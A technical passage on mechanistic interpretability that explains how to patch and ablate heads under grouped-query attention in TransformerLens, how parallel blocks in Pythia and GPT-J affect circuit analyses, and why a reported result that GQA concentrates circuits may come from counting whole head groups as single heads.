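With shared keys and values, the activations inside one attention layer have different numbers of entries. The table leaves out the batch and position dimensions.

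| Hook | Contents | Entries | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_q` | queries | $H$ | 12 vectors of 128 |
| `hook_k`, `hook_v` | keys, values | $G$ | 2 vectors of 128 each |
| `hook_pattern` | attention patterns | $H$ | 12 patterns |
| `hook_z` | weighted sums of values | $H$ | 12 vectors of 128 |
| `hook_result` | each head's output to the stream | $H$ | 12 vectors of 1,536 |
| `hook_attn_out` | sum of all heads' outputs | 1 | 1 vector of 1,536 |

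In the older interface, TransformerLens computes the $G$ keys and values, passes them through their hooks, and then copies each one $r$ times. Editing a value at `hook_v` therefore affects every head in its group.

The ungrouping option, `set_ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, moves the copying to before the hooks. The model then multiplies its input by $H$ key matrices and $H$ value matrices, many of them identical, so `hook_k` and `hook_v` have $H$ entries each. This adds little computation and leaves the output unchanged, but it lets a script edit the copy that belongs to one query head. If separate key and value inputs are also turned on, the model computes each query head's key and value from separate copies of the residual stream, so a tool can patch an edge from an earlier component to that head's key alone.

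The newer interface has a switch for separate query, key and value inputs, but TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists no ungrouping option. Two runs achieve the same result:

1. Run the clean prompt with the shared key or value patched, and record entry $h$ of `hook_z`.
2. Run the clean prompt again, and replace only entry $h$ of `hook_z` with the recorded vector.

This gives the same result as patching head $h$'s ungrouped copy, because that copy affects the rest of the model only through the head's weighted sum of values.

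### Three units of intervention

| Unit | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| one query head's output (`hook_z`, entry $h$) | head $h$ | Does the behaviour depend on what this head writes? |
| one key-value head (`hook_k` or `hook_v`, entry $g$) | all $r$ heads in the group | Does it depend on the keys or values that this group shares? |
| one ungrouped copy of a key or value | head $h$, through its keys or its values only | Which heads in the group carry the effect? |

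If patching value head 0 at the token "Mary" lowers the logit of "Mary" on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at least one of query heads 0 to 5, which share it, must be passing on information from that token. Patching the value head's six ungrouped copies one at a time shows which query heads do so. Patching head 3's output would mix two possible causes, because on the corrupted prompt the head may attend to different tokens as well as copy different values.

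Zeroing value head 0 at every position disables six query heads, half of those in the layer, because their weighted sums, and so their outputs, become zero. Zeroing key head 0 instead gives all six heads equal scores for every token they can see, so they attend uniformly and still copy values. An analyst who ablates heads in both Pythia and Qwen2.5 has to decide which unit to call a head, since each value head in Pythia serves only one query head.

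In Qwen2.5, the effect of zeroing a value head also depends on how the library has processed the weights. With the original weights, `hook_v` includes the value bias, so zeroing removes it. By default, compatibility mode moves this bias into the attention layer's output bias, which zeroing the head doesn't change. Replacing the values with their mean avoids the discrepancy.

Zeroing one ungrouped value copy at every position is the same as zeroing that head's `hook_z`. Intervening on the value copy and intervening on `hook_z` give different results when the analyst patches in activations from another prompt or edits only some positions.

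The effect of ablating a whole group may not equal the sum of its heads' separate effects. Zeroing the shared value removes any backup heads in the same group, while ablating one head at a time leaves them in place. Two heads can also push the answer in opposite directions, so patching the shared value has almost no effect even though patching it for either head alone has a large one. A search that scores only key-value heads would miss both heads.

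### The argument over ungrouping

The case for patching one copy of a shared key or value has three premises:

1. Giving each query head its own copy leaves the model's function unchanged, because the copies are equal.
2. In the copied graph, each copy is a separate activation, so replacing one and running the rest of the model gives a definite result.
3. This result shows how much of the shared head's effect passes through one query head in the original model.

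The first two premises follow from the arithmetic, but the third is disputed. Because the original model has one value vector per group at each token, critics can object that no single state of it would produce the patched result. If they are right, the experiment's results apply to a hypothetical model rather than the original.

For values, the claim about states holds when all positions are considered. A head's attention pattern is a triangular matrix because no token attends to later ones, and the softmax makes every diagonal entry positive. The matrix is therefore invertible, so the head's weighted sums at all positions determine the values. After a patch to head 1's copy, no single set of values could produce both heads' sums, since head 1's could come only from the corrupted values and head 2's only from the clean ones.

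The claim can fail at a single position. In the earlier worked example, tokens $a$ and $b$ have values (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the two heads' weighted sums are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Replacing $a$'s value with zeros for head 1 alone changes the sums to (0, 1) and (1, 3). Shared values of (−0.5, 0) at $a$ and (1.5, 4) at $b$ would give the same two sums.

For keys, the claim that no shared key could produce the patched scores often fails on short prompts. A key in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 128 numbers. If 21 positions attend to it, each through six heads, the patch sets 126 scores. As long as the queries are linearly independent, some shared key produces all of them. But there may be no real prompt that produces that key, so critics can restate the objection in terms of states that actually occur.

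Path patching in ordinary models also produces results that no single stream state could. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of a layer compute their queries, keys and values from the same stream vector of 768 numbers. Path patching gives one head's key a different input and leaves the inputs to the other 35 queries, keys and values unchanged. Those 35 contain 2,240 numbers computed from the stream, normally enough to determine its normalised value completely, so no single stream state could produce both them and the patched key. Rejecting ungrouped patches for this reason would mean rejecting most edge-level work on GPT-2 too.

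Mueller and colleagues note that people often argue for patching over adding noise because patching gives each component a value it would actually have on some input. An ungrouped copy meets this standard because it holds the shared head's value from the corrupted prompt. The resulting mix of clean and corrupted values is artificial, but so is the mix produced by patching only one head in GPT-2.

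Ungrouping is no worse than path patching because, as the two-run procedure shows, an ungrouped patch is a path patch from the shared key or value through one query head. It gives good evidence about which heads carry an effect, but it doesn't show what would happen if an earlier component stopped writing to the shared key, since that would change the attention scores of all $r$ heads. To answer that question, or to predict the effect of a permanent edit to the key or value weights, the analyst should patch the shared head.

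### Common errors

Most indexing errors come from using a query head's number where a key-value head's number is needed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, index 1 in `hook_z` is query head 1, which uses key-value head 0. Index 1 in `hook_v` is key-value head 1, which serves query heads 6 to 11. Looping over all 12 heads in `hook_v` exposes the mistake with an error at index 2, but a script meant to patch only query head 1 runs normally and affects query heads 6 to 11 instead.

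Weights have the same problem. In the older interface, `W_K` has one entry per query head, but in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* it has one per key-value head. The second entry for a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore belongs to key-value head 0 in the older interface and key-value head 1 in the newer one.

Code that copies keys and values by hand can also get the order wrong. The correct PyTorch function, `repeat_interleave`, produces the order 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. `repeat` produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which has the right shape but pairs six of the 12 query heads with the wrong keys.

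In models that store queries, keys and values in one fused matrix, an edit meant for one query head can also change the keys and values that other heads use. TransformerLens' `use_attn_in` option gives each query head its own copy of the layer's input. The library's older interface blocks this option for models with shared keys and values. *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) shows that the newer interface allows it and computes the $G$ keys and values from the first $G$ copies. With 12 query heads and two key-value heads, editing copy 1 changes query head 1's query and also the keys and values used by heads 6 to 11. The library's tests had not run this branch of the code by May 2026. Using separate inputs for queries, keys and values avoids the problem.

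In a model with parallel blocks, even one same-layer edge in a published circuit means the tool used the wrong graph. The circuit's other edges are also suspect, because false edges can displace real ones and distort the test of the circuit's faithfulness.

When a model shares keys and values, counting a group of query heads as one head makes a few heads seem to account for most of the model's behavior. The signs of this are effects much larger than those of any single query head, and head numbers that are always below $G$. A label such as "L5H1" is ambiguous because it can refer to query head 1 or key-value head 1.

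Double counting affects gradient estimates like those in *Attribution Patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum. For a shared value $v_g$ at one token, with $v^{(h)}$ for head $h$'s copy and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss or other measure, the estimate splits exactly:

$$(v'_g - v_g)^\top \nabla_{v_g}\mathcal{L} \;=\; \sum_{h \in g} (v'_g - v_g)^\top \nabla_{v^{(h)}}\mathcal{L}$$

The gradient at the shared value is the sum of the gradients over the group. If the per-head copies of the value in a group of six heads have scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, the shared value's score is 1.0. An analyst who assigns 1.0 to each head gets a total of 6.0. This error produces identical scores for all $r$ neighbouring heads in a group. Adding a head's value score to its output score also counts the same effect twice, because the values influence the model only through the output.

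The copies' effects are guaranteed to add up to the group's effect only when they are estimated with gradients, since under exact patching they can add up to more or less. Gradient estimates for keys can be far too small when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because the softmax is then almost flat. Any important result should therefore be confirmed with exact patching.

Each error has a short test:

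| Error | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| wrong head index | for every query head, multiply its recorded pattern by the values your code assigns to it, and compare with `hook_z` | all $H$ heads match, up to rounding |
| edge that does not exist | count the tool's edges into the layer-0 MLP of a parallel model with rotary positions | one |
| group counted as one head | ablate one "head" and count the entries of `hook_z` that change in that layer | one for a query head, $r$ for a value head |
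| double-counted attributions | add up the scores of a group's ungrouped copies | the sum equals the shared key's or value's score |

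## What circuits in parallel-block models look like

Researchers have found the same types of attention head in Pythia as in GPT-2, and Pythia and GPT-J join word fragments in much the same way as sequential models. No study so far has shown that the missing edge from attention to the MLP in the same layer changed a circuit. But few studies could have detected such a change, because most compare models that also differ in training data, tokenizer or position encoding, and some examine the residual stream only between layers.

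The edge should matter most when attention gathers information and an MLP then transforms it, which takes at least two layers in a parallel model. Researchers have studied one such computation, joining word fragments, in both designs.

### Joining word fragments in Llama 2 7B

When a word spans several tokens, the model must identify the word they form. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Llama 2 7B, which has sequential blocks. They artificially split 8,933 English words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble", and used each unsplit word as a reference.

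Canonicity, the measure of success, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last fragment and at the unsplit word, both taken after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. It also predicts behaviour, as the model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word in 78% of splits in the top fifth for canonicity, but only 24% of those in the bottom fifth.

To separate attention from the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that worked with one that failed:

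| Shared fragment | Split that works | Split that fails | Main source of the difference at the last fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | what attention brings from the first fragment |
| first | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | the last fragment's own embedding |

The numbers in brackets are canonicity scores. For each pair, the researchers copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the final state moved towards the successful word, where 0% means no effect and 100% means the patched run matched the successful one.

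When the two runs shared their last fragment, patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, and patching anything earlier did nothing. When they shared their first fragment, patching that output closed only 1%, because it was almost identical in the two runs, while patching the layer-1 MLP's output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal from the first fragment and that the MLP combines it with the last one.

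The signal passes mainly through three of the layer's 32 heads. Patching all three closed 39% of the gap, while patching head 27 alone closed 17%. Patching the layer-1 attention output closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, but only 6.2% for ordinary text pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

If attention and the MLP in layer 1 do this work one after the other, the signal must travel along the same-layer edge from attention to the MLP, but neither 53% figure isolates that edge. Patching the attention output changes the input to every later component as well as to the layer-1 MLP. In pairs with the same first fragment, patching the MLP's output transfers the MLP's response to a different last fragment, but the MLP receives nearly the same signal from attention in both runs.

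One result suggests that a later MLP does much of the combining. In pairs that share their last fragment, where the difference has to come through attention, the MLP with the largest effect (28%) was in layer 2. That MLP receives the layer-1 attention output through an edge between layers, which a parallel model also has. An analyst could measure the same-layer edge directly by patching the layer-1 attention output only where it enters the layer-1 MLP.

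### What the depth table can say about block type

Busigin and Pinter repeated the analysis in twelve models and found the two stages in all of them. For each model, they patched the whole stream at the last fragment after each layer, using pairs with the same last fragment, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. The table adds each model's block type to their results.

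| Model | Block | Positions | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% reached, 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | parallel | rotary | 82.8% | layer 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | parallel | rotary | 74.0% | layer 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | parallel | rotary | 59.9% | layer 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | parallel | rotary | 62.2% | layer 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | sequential | rotary | 60.5% | layer 2 | 5 | 5 |
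| Gemma 2 2B | sequential | rotary | 51.9% | layer 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | sequential | ALiBi | 51.0% | layer 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | sequential | learned | 4.0% | layer 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | sequential | learned | 2.3% | layer 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | sequential | learned | 2.3% | layer 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | sequential | learned | 25.8% | layer 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | sequential | learned | 15.7% | layer 10 | 13 | 14 |

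"Learned" means trained position vectors, as in GPT-2. ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. Busigin and Pinter attribute the difference in depth to position encoding. They suggest that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, but they have not tested this explanation. They also compared depth, width, parameter count, training data, tokenizer and MLP activation, and found that none of these factors separated the fast models from the slow ones, but they did not compare block type.

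Accounting for block type does not weaken their conclusion. Among the sequential models alone, the two with rotary positions reach 80% at layer 2, while the five with learned positions reach it only at layers 5 to 10, so block type cannot explain this difference.

The table gives much weaker evidence about the effect of block type itself. All four parallel models have rotary positions, so only the six rotary models allow a comparison. For two fragments, the parallel models reach 80% at layers 1, 3, 3 and 3, and the sequential ones at layers 2 and 2. The three Pythia models share their training data and tokenizer, so it is fairer to count them as one family, which makes the average layer 2 for both designs. GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B have the same block type, width and training data, yet they reach 80% two layers apart. Variation of this size could easily hide a delay of one layer, which is what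 the missing edge would most naturally cause.

The measure is also poorly suited to finding such a delay, because the layers after the patch run as usual and their MLPs can still combine the fragments. The patch works as soon as enough information from the first fragment has arrived, whether or not an MLP has used it. By the end of layer 1, the only path from attention to an MLP in GPT-J runs from the attention in layer 0 to the MLP in layer 1. That MLP may combine the fragments, or later MLPs may.

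A better test would measure the lag between the two stages in each model. Busigin and Pinter patched the MLP outputs separately, and across the rotary models the damage peaked between layers 1 and 4, during or just after the layers where attention read the first fragment. In a parallel model, the MLP that first uses the signal must be at least one layer after the attention that delivered it, while in a sequential model the two can be in the same layer.

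### Copying, names and numbers in Pythia

Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints for each model, which made Pythia a natural choice for studying how circuits form. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. Their four tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender.

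The parallel-block models studied had the types of attention head already known from other models, including induction heads and name movers. Most developed induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later in training, but the overall method for solving indirect object identification (IOI) stayed the same.

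One type of head behaves differently in Pythia than in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads attend to earlier words and lower the probability of predicting them again. In GPT-2 small they reduce performance on IOI by lowering the logit of the correct name, but in Pythia they improve it by lowering the logit of the incorrect name. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already strongly predicted in these heads' input, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Their explanation does not involve the order of attention and MLP.

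Parallel blocks give little reason to expect a different IOI circuit, because its central links run from head to head and parallel blocks keep all of those links. A difference is more likely in the greater-than circuit, which runs from attention into late MLPs in GPT-2 small. But Tigges and colleagues tracked only attention heads over training, because they considered the general role of MLPs poorly understood. Their results therefore support the claim that types of head carry over to Pythia, but provide little evidence about the links from heads to MLPs.

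*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares Pythia-160M with GPT-2 small. Both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so their graphs differ only in GPT-2's 144 same-layer edges. Factual recall depended mainly on a single head in both models. The models differed much more in how they did numeric comparison, which was concentrated in two heads in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia involved five heads in layers 5, 7 and 8 and an MLP component in layers 10 and 11. The same MLP component also contributed to subject-verb agreement.

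The graph doesn't support attributing this difference to the block type, because each model has the edges that the other's circuit needs. GPT-2 small also has edges from heads in layers 5 to 8 to MLPs 10 and 11, so it could have used Pythia's circuit, and Pythia could have used a circuit made of two heads. The models also differ in position encoding and training data. The description of GPT-2's circuit as narrow may partly reflect the method, since the earlier greater-than study found that late MLPs were important in GPT-2 small.

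Even a clear structural difference between circuits may mean little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a form of induction in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control set that followed natural token frequencies. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in total. Their search method, ACDC, removes edges one by one when patching them has little effect. They defined the graph to account for the parallel block.

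Circuits from different bands had different edges, and circuits for rare tokens were larger, but these differences did not reliably reflect differences in function. Edges found in only one band also helped in the others, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits that worked equally well. To check their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected that difference.

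If two searches of one model disagree this much, differences in edges between Pythia and a sequential model are weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. In the same study, a looser test that kept *all* outgoing edges of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In a sequential model, this test automatically restores the same-layer edge of every head in the circuit, so it can't show whether the circuit needs that edge.

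### Arithmetic and factual recall

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared arithmetic in two models with parallel blocks, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B, and one with sequential blocks, Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered addition and multiplication problems with operands from 0 to 99. The researchers examined the residual stream at the final "=" sign and located the directions that represent quantities such as a carry or the last digit of the answer.

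In all three models, most of these quantities formed a helix whose radius changes with the value, which Kumar and colleagues call a ribbon. They then removed related quantities from the stream to test whether each shape belonged to its own quantity or came from the others, and counted a shape as "owned" if the evidence for it grew. They also replaced the part of the stream in the relevant directions with its average and measured the loss of accuracy.

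| Model | Block | Owned shapes | Accuracy lost, all directions | Share of the loss from the shape's directions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | parallel | 18% | 15.4 points | 69% |
| Pythia 6.9B | parallel | 20% | 18.1 points | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sequential | 19% | 5.0 points | 42% |

The share of owned shapes is almost the same in the three models, but the ablation did about three times as much damage in the parallel ones. The parallel design could in principle explain this. After an ablation at the "=" sign, later heads can fetch the operands again. In a sequential model, the MLP in the same layer can use them immediately, while in a parallel model they first reach an MLP in the next layer. But most of the damage came from ablations around the middle of the network, which leaves a dozen or more layers for recovery, so a one-layer delay seems unlikely to explain a threefold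 difference. Llama 3.1 also differs from the parallel models in its training data, tokenizer and use of shared keys and values.

Kumar and colleagues read the residual stream only after each complete block. This makes the three models easy to compare, but the same-layer edge lies inside the block, so their measurements can't separate its contribution from the rest of the layer. They also examined only one token position and did not trace how the operands reached it.

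For factual recall, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) analyses how Pythia-6.9B selects between a known fact and a conflicting statement. Attention had most of its influence in early layers, while MLPs added more to the factual answer's logit in the last layers. This order could occur with parallel or sequential blocks, because the two effects are many layers apart.

Comparing such contributions between designs requires care. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP receive the same input, so neither contribution includes a response to the other. In GPT-2, the MLP also receives the output of the same layer's attention, and its contribution includes its response to that output. If that response is large, analyzing GPT-2 this way attributes to the MLP an effect that began in attention.

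In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones, in fourteen models from six families. Attention contributed more than the MLP at the layer where truth was easiest to read, and one block later the MLP's contribution worked against the direction. Before running the experiment, Vicidomini predicted that Phi-2, which has parallel blocks, would differ from the sequential models. The prediction failed on one measure, but another measure did show a difference. Because Phi-2 was the only parallel model tested, neither result can be confidently attributed to block type.

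### Removing or rerouting the same-layer edge

Other researchers have changed the edge itself, which comes closer to testing its importance. But they measured loss or scores on general language tasks and did not trace circuits.

The argument that a model can do without the edge from attention to the MLP in the same block starts from the fact that attention outputs are small compared with the residual stream. Sonkar and Baraniuk add that the MLP's main function is to keep the vectors for different tokens from becoming alike. In a transformer without MLPs, the average cosine similarity between token vectors approached 1 within a few layers. Parallel blocks prevented this about as well as sequential ones. If this were all the MLP did, it would hardly need the latest attention output.

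The word-fragment results are hard to reconcile with that, because they show an MLP doing something much more specific and a weak signal having a large effect. In Llama 2, the output of the three important heads was only slightly aligned with the embedding of the complete word (average cosine similarity 0.053), but patching those heads still closed 39% of the gap. An MLP can be very sensitive to a small change in the right direction, so the length of the attention output doesn't reliably indicate its importance in a circuit.

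Some of the parallel models' scores on individual tasks changed more than the averages Sonkar and Baraniuk report. The parallel BERT improved from 85.0 to 86.8 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but fell from 86.6 to 85.5 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The parallel RoBERTa's largest drop was on sentence similarity, from 92.4 to 91.0. Changes in both directions suggest that some of this is noise from retraining, and the scores don't link the changes to particular heads or MLPs.

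In *First Attentions Last*, cutting the same-layer edges damaged a trained GPT-2 model, so some GPT-2 circuits probably use them. A model trained without these edges reached nearly the same perplexity, which is a reason to expect that Pythia, which also lacks them, performs similar tasks through other paths.

In the rerouting experiments, the first layer's attention output had the largest gradient of any layer, and removing attention from that layer raised perplexity far more than removing it from any later one. This is why the design routes that output to every MLP. A second version, FAL+, also keeps the same-layer edges. It had lower perplexity than the version without them, so these edges still seem to help when every MLP already has the first layer's output. However, FAL+ also has an extra normalisation step in each block, which may account for some of the difference.

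None of these results shows which circuits changed. Loss is an average over all tokens, so an edge that is essential for a rare task can have almost no effect on it. Two models can also have equal loss even if one combines word fragments within a single layer and the other uses two layers. The reasons developers gave for using parallel blocks were not claims about circuits either. Black and colleagues cite comparable early loss curves from the code behind GPT-J, and Biderman and colleagues adopted parallel blocks partly because they "do not harm performance".

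### Stopping attention or the MLP in Pythia-410M

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) separated the contributions of attention and the MLPs in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. For each layer $k$, they removed either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from layer $k$ onwards. On two prompts, they recorded how far the model's original top prediction for the next word fell in the ranking.

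Removing the MLPs from an early layer onwards pushed that word down by several orders of magnitude. Removing attention had a much smaller effect, and the effect generally shrank when the removal began at a later layer. In a separate test, Nishikawa and colleagues removed attention only at positions before the last one. Predictions at those earlier positions also tended to change less as $k$ increased, but the pattern varied between words in the same prompt. They suggest that attention first organises information across the sequence and that MLPs then refine the prediction at each position.

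They say that the distinction between sequential and parallel blocks is not the main point of their work, and that the method should apply to both. The method does, but the numbers have a different meaning in each design:

| Removed from layer $k$ onwards | First MLP whose input changes, sequential | First MLP whose input changes, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| attention | layer $k$ | layer $k+1$ |
| MLPs | none left to respond | none left to respond |

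When the removal of attention begins in layer 23, the last layer of Pythia-410M, no MLP's input changes, so the experiment measures only what the last heads write directly to the output. In a sequential model with the same number of layers, it would also measure the last MLP's response. The parallel design therefore makes attention look less important in this comparison than it would in a sequential model that relied on its same-layer edges from attention to MLP. The design doesn't have this effect on the removal of MLPs, because a layer's attention doesn't receive the output of that layer's MLP in either design.

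This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between attention and the MLPs. The gap was very large for early values of $k$, when many later MLPs lose input from attention in either design. It matters more for the late layers, where the study found that removing attention had the smallest effects. Running the same experiment on a sequential model would show how much of the decline depends on the block design. The study used only two prompts, so testing more would help show how much depends on the text.

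### When the block type can be set aside

Some researchers acknowledge that Pythia has parallel blocks but assume that this does not affect their conclusions. Whether that assumption holds depends on what they measure. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) define a sequential block, note that Pythia's blocks are parallel, and do not expect this to affect their results strongly. They study whether a network's internal states can be matched to the steps of an algorithm, and prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match *any* network to *any* algorithm. In their experiments on IOI, such mappings perfectly matched even Pythia models with random weights.

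Their assumption is reasonable here. The main theorem treats each layer as a single function from one state to the next, so it does not depend on the order of the parts within a layer. The experiments use the actual Pythia models, so their measurements already include the parallel block. The assumption would be much riskier in a study that claimed to find attention and an MLP working one after the other within a single layer.

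*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) overlooks the difference between parallel and sequential blocks. It describes Pythia-6.9B as having the same architecture as OPT-6.7B, a sequential model with learned position embeddings. The paper also reports that reordering layers harms Pythia more than Llama 2 7B or Mistral-7B. Pythia's parallel blocks may explain this. Moving a whole sequential layer preserves the link from its attention to its MLP. In a parallel model, every link from attention to an MLP runs between two layers, so reordering them can break it.

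This explanation is untested, and the three models also differ in their training. But it shows how the block could affect a result even when the experiment never touches anything inside a layer. The block can also confound comparisons that use Pythia to represent some other feature. Venkatesh, for example, uses Pythia to represent multi-head attention in a comparison with Qwen2.5, although the two families also have different blocks.

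## Whether grouped-query attention concentrates circuits

Venkatesh concludes from comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 that GQA confines circuits to one or a few heads, which would make most current models easier to analyse than their size suggests. The evidence does not establish that conclusion, because the paper almost certainly counted a whole group of six or seven query heads as one head in Qwen2.5, and because the two families differ in much more than shared keys and values.

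### The comparison

Venkatesh tested Pythia with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. For IOI, Venkatesh ablated one head at a time on 20 sentences and scored each by how far the logit difference between the two names fell. Venkatesh then removed heads in order of importance on 500 sentences and counted how many removals it took to cut the logit difference by 80%.

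The induction test used 200 sequences of random tokens. The factual test used 493 facts with one-token answers, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh ran the factual test once on all the facts that a model completed correctly, and once on only the facts that all three models in its family completed correctly.

IOI took 1 removal in every Qwen2.5 model and 2 to 5 in Pythia. In the models with about 1.5 billion parameters, induction took 6 removals in Qwen2.5 and 22 in Pythia, and shared facts took 1 in Qwen2.5 and 50 in Pythia. Venkatesh attributes the difference to one key-value head serving several query heads, so that removing it creates a bottleneck that MHA lacks.

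That explanation may describe the ablation better than it describes the model, because removing six query heads at once tends to do more damage than removing one, whether or not the six form a circuit.

### One query head or a whole group

The paper links to no code, but its list of the five most important IOI heads in each model comes close to settling what was ablated:

| Model | Five highest-scoring heads | Groups |
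|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | layer 23: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | all in heads 0 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | layer 0: 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | all in heads 6 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 0: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | all in heads 0 to 6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | five heads in layers 12, 10, 0, 23 and 15 | none shared |

In each Qwen2.5 model, the five heads share one key-value head and appear in numerical order. A sorted list looks like this when its entries are tied, and zeroing a shared value would give every query head in the group the same score. Five separately measured heads would come out in ascending order only once in 120 times, and here it happened in all three models. (The 7B list starts at head 1 instead of head 0, perhaps because of rounding.)

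The paper's wording supports the same conclusion. It mentions "value zeroing" and says that ablating one key-value head removes a whole row of query heads. It also refers to "KV head 1" in Qwen2.5-1.5B where a table lists head 6, the first query head that uses key-value head 1.

If each removal did zero the value shared by a whole group, the number of removals has to be converted into a number of groups. Once a shared value is zero, removing another head from the same group changes nothing, so the removal that crosses the 80% line must affect a new group. Two removals therefore affect two groups, and six removals affect between two and six.

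| Task | Model size | Pythia: heads removed | Qwen2.5: removals reported | Qwen2.5: query heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | small | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| | medium | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| | large | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Induction | small | over 20 | 2 | 14 |
| | medium | 22 | 6 | 12 to 36 |
| | large | 28 | 6 | 14 to 42 |
| Facts each model knew | small | 135 | 1 | 7 |
| | medium | 36 | 1 | 6 |
| | large | 4 | 1 | 7 |
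| Shared facts | small | 135 | 1 | 7 |
| | medium | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| | large | 93 | 1 | 7 |

If "one head" meant one query head, the reported numbers stand. If it meant a group, the IOI result reverses, because every Qwen2.5 model lost more query heads than the Pythia model of similar size. The induction result could hold or reverse in the two larger sizes. Only the factual result clearly holds under both readings, although Pythia-6.9B needed fewer heads than Qwen2.5-7B on the facts that each model recalled correctly.

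The IOI claim still doesn't hold if we count key-value heads in both families. One key-value head is 1.8% of the 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the two heads removed from Pythia-1.4B are 0.5% of its 384.

The converted numbers are upper limits on how many query heads the task needs, because one head in the group might account for the whole effect while the other five contribute nothing. Patching the ungrouped copies one at a time would show which heads matter, but Venkatesh did not do this.

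### Other differences between the two families

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of GQA would take matched models. The paper doesn't mention that Pythia's blocks are parallel and Qwen2.5's are sequential. This difference could push the results in the direction Venkatesh found. Removing a head changes the input to the same layer's MLP in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, so it can do more damage in Qwen2.5.

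Sequential blocks alone don't concentrate IOI in a single head, though. GPT-2 small has sequential blocks and MHA, and Wang and colleagues traced its IOI behaviour to 26 heads, including backups that take over when others fail.

The IOI measurements look odd. Pythia-1.4B had an average logit difference of only 0.408 before any ablation, whereas Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured 4.00 in the smaller Pythia 1B with a similar prompt. The prompts or the scoring must differ in some way. With a baseline of 0.408, a drop of 0.33 counts as 80% damage, so small effects can determine whether a model needs two heads or five.

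Twenty sentences is also a small sample for ranking hundreds of heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top head's effect was 1.86 in the ranking and 2.40 in a later check. A poor ranking makes a circuit look more diffuse than it is, because heads that do nothing get removed before heads that matter. This distortion would be greatest in Pythia, because its largest effects were only between 0.1 and 0.25.

Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports one in every model it tested, including Pythia-160M. Venkatesh also reports a loss about 7.7 higher than random guessing would give, which suggests a problem with the test.

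Venkatesh also argues that GQA circuits are more stable, because the top heads in Qwen2.5 were the same for shared facts as for all the facts a model knew, while those in Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B changed. But the two sets of facts overlap much more in Qwen2.5, where the 230 shared facts make up 70% to 86% of what each model knew. Pythia's 84 shared facts make up only 32% of what the 1.4B model knew and 24% of what the 6.9B model knew. In Pythia-160M, the shared facts make up 92% of what the model knew, and the number of heads was 135 for both sets. Much of the apparent stability could come from testing nearly the same facts twice.

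### What removing layer-0 attention can show

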